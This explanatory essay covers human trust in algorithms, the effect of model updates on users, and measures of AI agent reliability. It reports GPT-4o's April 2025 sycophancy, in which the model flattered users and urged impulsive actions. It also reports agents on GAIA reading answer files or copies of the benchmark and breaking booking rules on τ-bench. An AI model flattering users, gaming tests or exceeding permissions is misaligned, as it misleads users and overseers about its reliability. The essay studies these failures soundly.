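Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a society for the study of judgement, to predict the result of the third task. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human's advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, so they apparently overestimated how much people distrust algorithms.

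The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, the aversion appeared after people saw the model's errors. Those who had not seen it perform also chose it more often than they chose a person, as Logg and colleagues point out.

Another difference is that Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with other people's advice, while most of the 2015 participants compared it with their own judgement. People tend to overrate their own judgement, whether the alternative is an algorithm or another person. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without any practice forecasts, people's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement than when it was someone else's. Dietvorst and colleagues had seen the same pattern across two of their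 experiments.

The measures also differ, because someone can give advice a weight of 45% and still be unwilling to hand over the decision. "Appreciation" is therefore relative. The advice on the man's weight was within a pound of the truth, so people would have done best to adopt it almost completely, but on average they moved less than halfway towards it. By the standard of calibrated trust, they relied too little on the algorithm and even less on advice from people.

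National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. Neither trust nor distrust of algorithms seems to be universal. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, and that many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, while many others did not.

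### Errors on easy tasks

In these experiments, an error was a number that was off by some amount. Many automated aids instead give answers that are either right or wrong, and users notice what kind of question the aid got wrong.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, showed students photographs of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. Students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, students trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

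An explanation can therefore make errors more forgivable without making them easier to predict. To improve calibration, it has to help the user tell good answers from bad ones. For example, a user who knows that an aid mistakes tree shadows for people can check the photographs with trees and accept the rest. A general statement that the aid has limits would not help the user decide which photographs to check.

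Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) studied errors that users would not have made themselves. Participants searched for targets in images with the help of an automated aid. For some, the aid failed only on difficult images, while for others it failed only on easy images or on both kinds. Participants who saw the aid fail on easy images trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult images, where they most needed help. They also performed worse overall. It made little difference whether the errors on easy images were misses or false alarms.

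The participants' reasoning would be sound for a human colleague, because someone who cannot see a soldier standing in the open is unlikely to find one behind a bush. But a machine may use quite different features of the image, so images that are easy for a person can be hard for the machine.

This gives designers a reason to fix easy errors first. But easy errors are the ones users can see, so if a designer fixes only those, users will trust the aid more even though they are least able to catch the errors that remain.

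### Generalising from one answer

A soldier-detecting aid does one job, but people use a language model for thousands of tasks and can test it on only a few, so they have to guess how well it will do the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term *human generalization function* for how seeing a model answer one question correctly or incorrectly changes a person's belief about how it will answer another. They gathered about 19,000 examples covering 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions, and found that people generalise in consistent ways that a computer can learn to predict.

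They then asked how well models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones, because people who had seen them succeed on some questions relied on them for others that they got wrong.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy and 50 are hard. An old model solves every easy task and no hard one, so users learn to give it only the easy ones and get 50 right answers. A new model solves 90 of the 100, with failures scattered among both kinds. Users see it solve hard tasks and give it everything. If a right answer is worth 1 and an uncaught error costs *L*, the old model is worth 50 and the new one

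90 − 10*L*.

The new model is worth less whenever *L* is greater than 4. Raising its accuracy to 95% raises that limit to 9, but when errors are serious enough, the weaker model that people understand is still safer.

Zhou and colleagues (2024, *Nature*) found scattered failures of this kind in several families of language models. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the largest models made errors at every level of difficulty. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers frequently missed errors on difficult questions.

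Both studies tested models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, which developers have since replaced, so the error rates they report may not apply to current models. The mismatch they describe depends on where a model fails as well as how often, so a rise in average accuracy does not necessarily reduce it. Users' knowledge of a model's weak spots can also go out of date when an update changes its behaviour.

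Evidence about how users respond to a system stays relevant longer than evidence about the system itself. Biswas and colleagues scripted their assistant's answers, so their finding that users' opinions of it carried over from one task to the next doesn't depend on any particular model.

That experiment also complicates the claim that people overreact to errors, because its participants were slow to change their beliefs after each answer. The 2015 airline results show some of the same slowness, since people who had seen the model's forecasts still expected it to rank about 16 states exactly, when the true figure was six. People may be slow to revise what they expect of a system and still quick to stop betting on it. The tasks also differ. A scripted answer is right or wrong, while a forecast is nearly always wrong by some amount, so people can notice an error almost every time.

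Biswas and colleagues found that participants who were generally inclined to trust automation, and those who knew more about AI, expected more of the assistant before seeing any of its answers.

Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. If a company gives its staff several assistants, the worst one may therefore make them less willing to use the others.

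## Updates that change how a system behaves

Users learn from experience which of a system's answers to check, and an update can make that knowledge wrong even if it makes the system more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know about the new errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

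### An assistant that changes halfway

To test this, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which they labelled 150 objects as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommended a label for each object and was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept the recommendation or choose "compute", which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Someone who accepted everything would break even on average (over 100 objects, 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0), so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed. Its errors followed a simple pattern, such as failing on blue squares.

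After 75 objects, the experimenters raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For a second, Marvin failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares. For a third, it began to fail on objects it had labelled correctly before. The second group did better than workers who had no update, while the third did worse because they had to learn the pattern again.

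The payments help explain this result. Five more right answers per 100 objects are worth at most 20 cents to a worker who knows exactly when to accept. One new error on a kind of object the worker always accepts also costs 20 cents, because the worker loses the 4 cents and pays the 16-cent penalty. One such error per 100 objects can therefore cancel the benefit of the update.

Smaller penalties would have made the update less harmful. But workers saw the result of each choice immediately, which made the new pattern easier to learn than it would be in most jobs. The doctor might wait weeks to find out that a prediction was wrong.

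### Compatibility and the cost of checking

Bansal and colleagues define the *compatibility* of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

A score of 1 means that the update brings no new errors.

Suppose again that a check costs $5 and an uncaught error costs $200. The old version is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the user has learned to check only the other 20. The new version is right on 90, but 8 of its 10 errors are among the 80 cases the user doesn't check. It gets 72 of those 80 right, so its compatibility is 0.90.

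| Version and what the user checks | Cost of checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, the 20 cases it gets wrong | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| New version, the same 20 cases | 100 | 8 | 1,700 |
| New version, everything | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| New version, the 10 cases it gets wrong | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The update halves the number of errors and makes the user's costs 17 times higher until the habit changes. Among the cases the user leaves unchecked, the error rate is now 1 − *C*. By the checking rule, the old habit still makes sense only if

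1 − *C* < *c*/*L*,

which here requires a compatibility above 97.5%. A score of 0.90 may sound high, but it is what one would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated. The new version fails on 10% of the cases the old one got right and on 10% of those it got wrong.

This update hurts only the user who checks selectively, whose trust in the old version was the best calibrated. Checking everything costs 500 with either version, and the cost of checking nothing falls from 4,000 to 2,000.

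If that user takes 100 cases to discover the new pattern, the update costs them an extra 1,600. They then save 50 per 100 cases, so they need another 3,200 cases to recover the loss. If the developer announces the update and the user checks all of the first 100 cases, the extra cost is 400, which they recover in 800 cases.

### Training against new errors

Standard training does not take into account which cases the previous version got right. To measure the effect, Bansal and colleagues used two types of model and three tasks (predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans), each time training one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance every time, but compatibility was only between 0.40 and 0.76. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these scores may be lower than a routine update would produce.

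Their remedy adds a penalty to the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

new loss = *L* + *λD*.

Here *L* is the usual loss, not what it stood for in the checking rule. *D* equals *L* on examples the old version got right and zero on the rest, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Examples the old version got right therefore count 1 + *λ* times as much as the others, or twice as much when *λ* = 1.

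In the full paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues report that developers can use this penalty to trade accuracy against compatibility. The workshop version shows that developers can increase compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but that the loss grows as the compatibility score rises. Training the updated system to imitate the old one is a cruder alternative because it also preserves the old system's mistakes.

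A new error also matters less to a user who would have checked that case anyway, so *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to individual users. In one set of results, the best variant for each user improved the trade-off by about 13% on average, but the gains varied widely. Simulated updates support both approaches, but they are weaker evidence than a trial with people who use the system at work.

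### The GPT-4o rollback

A chatbot's behaviour can also change in ways that a count of wrong answers would miss. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

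OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring these with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

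The update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers on the staff thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. The user trial was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because the ratings used in training also rewarded what users liked.

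Sycophancy makes a chatbot's approval less informative. Suppose half the business plans people show it are good, and it endorses 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 80% of the plans it endorses are good. If an update makes it endorse 95% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones, only 54% of the plans it endorses are good. A user who gives its approval the same weight as before will rely on it too much, and is unlikely to investigate because the answers are pleasant.

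OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* included style changes, such as a May update that made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers shorter and easier to read. Users can learn from such a note that something has changed, but not which of their requests will get different answers.

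### GPT-5 and the model router

OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. On 7 August 2025 it nevertheless began to move them all to GPT-5. The release notes quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) listed eight older models being retired from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. OpenAI gave no transition period, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

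OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a *router* that chose between them. The router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions of the models took over when users reached their usage limits. OpenAI kept training the router on data such as users' own choices of model, so how it chose could also change.

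GPT-5's router created a version of the mode problem in airliner cockpits. Similar questions could go to models of different ability, and users who didn't know which model had answered couldn't tell how far to trust the result. The router also failed for several hours on the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised that OpenAI would show more clearly which model was answering and make the reasoning model easier to select manually.

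Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some users objected to the router. Others found GPT-5 curt and less personable, according to Android Authority's *Hooray! ChatGPT Plus brings back legacy models alongside an updated GPT-5 experience* (2025). Within a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o and several other models for paying users and let them choose between automatic routing, a fast mode and a thinking mode. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* also reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed GPT-4o again.

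In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing questions to the reasoning model for users on its free and cheapest paid plans. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Users could more easily predict which model would answer, but hard questions no longer went to a stronger one automatically. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught users why slower answers are often better.

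On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had the warmth and support for creative work that people had missed. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure probably understates the model's popularity among the paying users who could select it. Business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that conversations and custom assistants moved to newer models automatically.

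Fifteen days' notice is better than none, but it is hardly "plenty". It may be enough for someone who uses ChatGPT for conversation, but someone who has spent months learning which of its answers to check would need to compare the old and new models on real work. They might not see enough difficult cases in two weeks.

### A regression in Claude Code

A product can also change while the model inside it stays the same. In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company had made to save time or shorten answers.

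| Period | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to write shorter messages | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete its earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after a break of more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. A user could have learned to trust the agent on long tasks and then found it unreliable only after such a break.

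Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff did not catch the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the reports seemed to describe a general, inconsistent decline and were hard to tell apart from ordinary complaints. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of evaluations.

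An individual user had little chance of confirming a drop of that size. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a user must run about 2,900 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That makes complaints easy to dismiss, although in this case the users were right.

Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product and explained how to restore the higher setting, but most users kept the new default. Like the optional fix for Tesla's Autopilot, the setting did little to help people who never changed it.

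Fortune (2026) reported that several users cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt Anthropic had dismissed their complaints. One thanked the company for its explanation but still did not trust that it had fixed everything. These were some of the most vocal users, so the reports don't show how many people lost trust or for how long. Anthropic said it would have more staff use the public version, test each line of the agent's instructions separately, and gradually release changes that might make the agent less capable.

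### Fixed versions and retirement notices

Developers can avoid some of these surprises through *version pinning*, which means using one fixed version of a model until they decide to change. They request that version by a dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", through an API, the interface that lets other programs call the model. Pinning gives developers time to learn where the model fails, but the company eventually withdraws the pinned version.

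In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, in *Model deprecations*, promised these minimum notice periods for models in their APIs:

| Type of model | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT-image-2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5-cyber-preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
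| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30 September to 30 November 2026 |

OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice of model retirements for safety or legal compliance. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for its remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, half the usual minimum, without stating a reason. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but every notice it issued between December 2025 and November 2026 gave about two months.

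When Anthropic retires a model from its API, requests to that model fail. This is inconvenient, but the developer knows at once that something has changed. ChatGPT replaces models automatically, which avoids the interruption but makes the change easier to miss. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a compromise in which organisations move to the newest models automatically but can turn on some older ones for a limited time.

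The software around a model can change even when the model is pinned. The problems in Claude Code came from its settings, instructions and handling of past reasoning, and Anthropic's API was unaffected. A developer who wants stable behaviour from an agent therefore has to pin those parts as well, and even then the same version may give different results when it repeats a task.

Both companies advise developers to test a replacement before switching. OpenAI suggests running typical requests through both models and comparing outputs, speed and cost. Developers also need to look at the cases that only the old model gets right, because an average score does not reveal them, as the example with 80 and 90 right answers showed. They then need to tell users what kind of cases these are.

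### The case for frequent updates

Updates bring improvements and fixes, and some faults are found only after release. OpenAI argues that real-world use exposes subtle problems its tests miss, and Anthropic says users' reports helped it find the faults in Claude Code. A company that updates often can also correct its mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did within days in April 2025. Keeping every old version available would use computing capacity, and Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones.

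Companies can still announce their updates and avoid making many changes at once. OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked harmless, and Anthropic's changes overlapped and obscured one another. Smaller releases to a few users at a time would have made both problems easier to trace.

Telling users about an update also affects how often updates are worthwhile. If the next update in the worked example arrives after 1,000 cases, a user who knew about the first one and checked everything for 100 cases would be 50 ahead by then, while a user who learned of it only from bad results would still be 1,150 behind.

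The best update policy depends on how people use the system. Automatic updates suit someone who checks every answer or uses a chatbot for low-stakes tasks. A hospital or software team that checks only some of the answers should be able to pin a version, test the next one on its own cases and choose when to switch. Urgent safety fixes are an exception, because a pinned version keeps any dangerous faults it has.

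## Measuring how predictable AI agents are

Developers usually compare AI agents by their average success rate on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. But two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can be very different to work with. If one always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, its users can learn to do those themselves. If the other has a one in five chance of failing on any task, its users can't learn from experience which results to check.

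In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures that detect such differences. Most automation researchers use "reliability" to mean a system's success rate. Rabanser and colleagues call that accuracy, and use "reliability" for how an agent succeeds and fails. They divide reliability into four dimensions taken from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

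| Dimension | Question | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, actions and costs across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy with faulty tools, new data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | How well its stated confidence matches its results |
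| Safety | How bad are its failures? | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are |

"Predictability" here covers only the agent's reports about its own work. Users can also learn from experience where an agent fails, but this learning depends more on how consistent the agent is.

### How they tested the agents

The researchers used two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Each question has one correct answer. The second was τ-bench, in which the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, such as changing a flight, and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Those errors had made agents look overconfident, since an agent that was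 sure of a correct answer lost marks when the answer key was wrong.

The researchers planned to run each task five times under identical conditions. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, faults in the agent's tools and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

The February preprint covered 14 models released up to late 2025. The final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. As of late November 2026, the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, had no results for newer models.

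Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable because, after the first version, the researchers corrected the formula for consistency and closed several loopholes in their GAIA set-up. Agents had been able to find the answers in a file on the test system, and many had gone straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark.

### Repeating the same task

For each task, let *p* be the share of runs that succeed. The task's *outcome consistency* is

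(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has *p* = 0.8, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36.

| Successful runs out of 5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent by this measure. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, succeeded in only 20.5% of its runs but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency. This makes sense for a measure of predictability, because users soon learn not to give an agent a task it never completes. The bottom of the scale is less intuitive, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would sometimes get the same result five times by luck, and would score 0.2 on average.

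The formula in the preprint was harsher because it mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree, so four successes in five runs counted the same as three. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report outcome consistency ranging from 30% to 75%. Those figures are in effect the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents in the final version score between 0.55 and 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks.

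The scores for single models seem to come from three runs per task instead of five. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks × 3) but is not possible with 130 runs (26 × 5). With three runs per task, the model's outcome consistency of 0.829 means that 5 of the 26 tasks had mixed results. The same calculation gives six tasks for GPT-5.2, using the scores in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and seven for Claude 3 Haiku. Differences of one or two tasks are too small to show a trend.

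If GPT-5.5 had been equally likely to fail on every task, about 13 tasks would have had mixed results, more than actually did. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain tasks, which helps anyone who repeatedly gives it the same kinds of work. But at least 7 of its 16 failures were on tasks that it completed in another run, and experience would have been a poor guide to whether it would complete those.

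Agents were less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives overall consistency scores of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. These overall scores also include the consistency of the agent's actions and costs. Agents tended to repeat the same types of action but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The amount of computing they used also varied, especially on GAIA, so a user could not easily predict what a task would cost.

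Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero wherever they could. Many products use a higher setting, so their agents may be less consistent than the ones tested.

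### Two ways for confidence to be right

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues sorted an agent's answers into groups with similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|.

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total. If the gap averages 10 percentage points, the score is 0.9.

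*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Each success is paired with each failure, and the score, called the AUROC, is the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A perfect score is 1, and random confidence scores 0.5. Ties usually count as half, but the formula printed in the paper counts them as zero.

The *Brier score* combines the two. If *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the version in the study is

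1 − average of (*c* − *y*)².

An agent gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. Rabanser and colleagues use this score alone as their overall measure of predictability.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, reports 80% confidence in each, and gets 80 right. Its calibration is perfect because its confidence equals its accuracy. Its discrimination is 0.5 because all 1,600 pairs of a success and a failure are tied. The squared error is 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure, which averages 0.16 and gives a Brier-based score of 0.84. Because the confidence is the same for every task, it doesn't help the user decide which ones to check. A user with time to check 20 would have to choose them at random and would find four of the 20 failures on average.

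A second agent also gets 80 right, but says 99% about each success and 89% about each failure.

| Agent | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 80% about everything | 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Says 99% about successes, 89% about failures | 0.81 | 1 | 0.84 |

The second agent is badly overconfident, but a user who noticed the pattern could find all 20 failures by checking every answer with confidence below 99%. The Brier-based score is nearly the same for both agents, so discrimination is more useful to a user deciding which answers to check.

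### What the agents' confidence was worth

In the preprint, recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones on both benchmarks. Discrimination, the ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench but mostly worsened on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues called predictability the weakest dimension and reported that most models discriminated no better than chance on one benchmark.

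In the final version, calibration has improved further, but discrimination on GAIA has still "largely stagnated or even degraded". Claude models were generally the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA, while every model was severely overconfident on τ-bench.

Rabanser and colleagues write that newer models have gained some ability to tell which τ-bench tasks they will get right. But when the researchers discarded each agent's least confident answers, accuracy among the rest rose no more for most models than if they had discarded answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

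The table shows results for three models on τ-bench. The last column is the Brier-based score a model would get by stating its own average accuracy as its confidence on every task. For accuracy *a*, that score is 1 − *a*(1 − *a*).

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier-based score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.380 | 0.837 |
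| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.695 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.844 | 0.837 |

GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than it would have by giving the same number every time. Its discrimination of 0.72 is a real improvement on 0.57 if it holds up, but the estimate is rough because the model failed only 16 times.

The improvement in calibration on τ-bench may also be less impressive than it looks. An agent that always reported 95% confidence would score 0.26 for calibration at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.85 at GPT-5.5's. Overconfident agents can therefore become better calibrated just by succeeding more often, without getting better at judging their limits. Higher accuracy can't explain the best result on GAIA, though. The leading agent in Princeton's *Benchmark* table has a calibration of 0.97 with an accuracy of 68.5%, so its stated confidence must have been close to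 its success rate.

High accuracy did not guarantee useful confidence. Averaged over both benchmarks, the most accurate of the 15 agents on the dashboard succeeded 80.0% of the time, but its discrimination was 0.54, tied for the lowest. The agent with the best discrimination, 0.75, had an accuracy of 74.6%. For comparison, the flag that caught 9 of 10 errors in the checking example has a discrimination of 0.89, and the flag that caught 8, which saved nothing over checking everything, has 0.83.

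The agents also gave their confidence after finishing, when they could look back over any errors they had made or encountered. This number can help a user decide which results to check, but it comes too late to help them decide which tasks to delegate. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents for a number because ordinary users of the leading models can do the same, but can't inspect the models' internal probabilities.

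### Faults, rewording and broken rules

The robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data arrived in a new format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

The high scores on the fault test are weak evidence that agents cope well with unreliable tools, because the agents would have seen few errors. The test software planned a fault in 20% of an agent's calls to its tools. According to the published outline of the code, the software then retried the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would see an error in about 2% of calls. An agent that made 20 calls would have roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing any errors.

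Reworded instructions caused more trouble. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same meaning. Most leading models handled these versions well on τ-bench, but several became much less accurate on GAIA. A likely reason is that an airline request in τ-bench allows only a few sensible sequences of actions, however the customer words it. On an open question like those in GAIA, a small difference in wording can send the agent to different websites, and each later step builds on what it found there. Users therefore can't assume that an agent that handled a request once will handle it again when it is worded differently.

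To measure safety, GPT-4o also checked the record of each run for rule breaches, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of 78 runs and GPT-5.5 in five. The average severity of the breaches changed much less, from 0.7 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 is the worst. The most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds. These counts depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which can be wrong.

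Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But their safety score is also an average, and that agent would get 0.99. A user deciding what to delegate needs to know what the worst breaches were.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. In the preprint, it improved only slightly over 18 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. In the final version, which covers 24 months, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

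Raw accuracy and reliability scores are hard to compare because the two scales leave different room for improvement. The lowest-ranked agent on the dashboard has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, partly because its robustness is already 0.92. The highest-ranked agent has 74.6% and 0.87. Its shortfall from a perfect score is about 70% smaller than the lowest-ranked agent's for accuracy and about 58% smaller for reliability. By this measure, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw scores.

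Rabanser and colleagues calculate that reliability would reach 100% in three years if it kept rising in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

They designed the measures to be independent of accuracy, but at least two are not. Calibration can improve as accuracy rises even if the confidence an agent reports stays the same, as the example of 95% confidence showed, and an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition. This strengthens their case, since rising accuracy should have raised the reliability score too. The lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA is better evidence than the overall trend, because discrimination does not rise automatically with accuracy and measures something users need.

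These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step. The researchers had not yet tested Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The scores also don't measure how likely an agent is to fail next month. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet suit AI agents, which face an open-ended range of tasks and conditions.

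### Would higher accuracy make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that pursuing accuracy alone would guarantee reliability only if accuracy were perfect, which agents are far from achieving on realistic tasks. An agent that never failed would be consistent and could truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. Among agents that do fail, one that fails on the same tasks in every run is easier to debug and deploy safely than an equally accurate one whose failures change from run to run.

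They add that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, so accuracy will probably stay well below 100%. This part of the reply is weaker, because someone who uses an agent to process refunds cares about its accuracy on refunds, which can keep rising even as benchmarks get harder.

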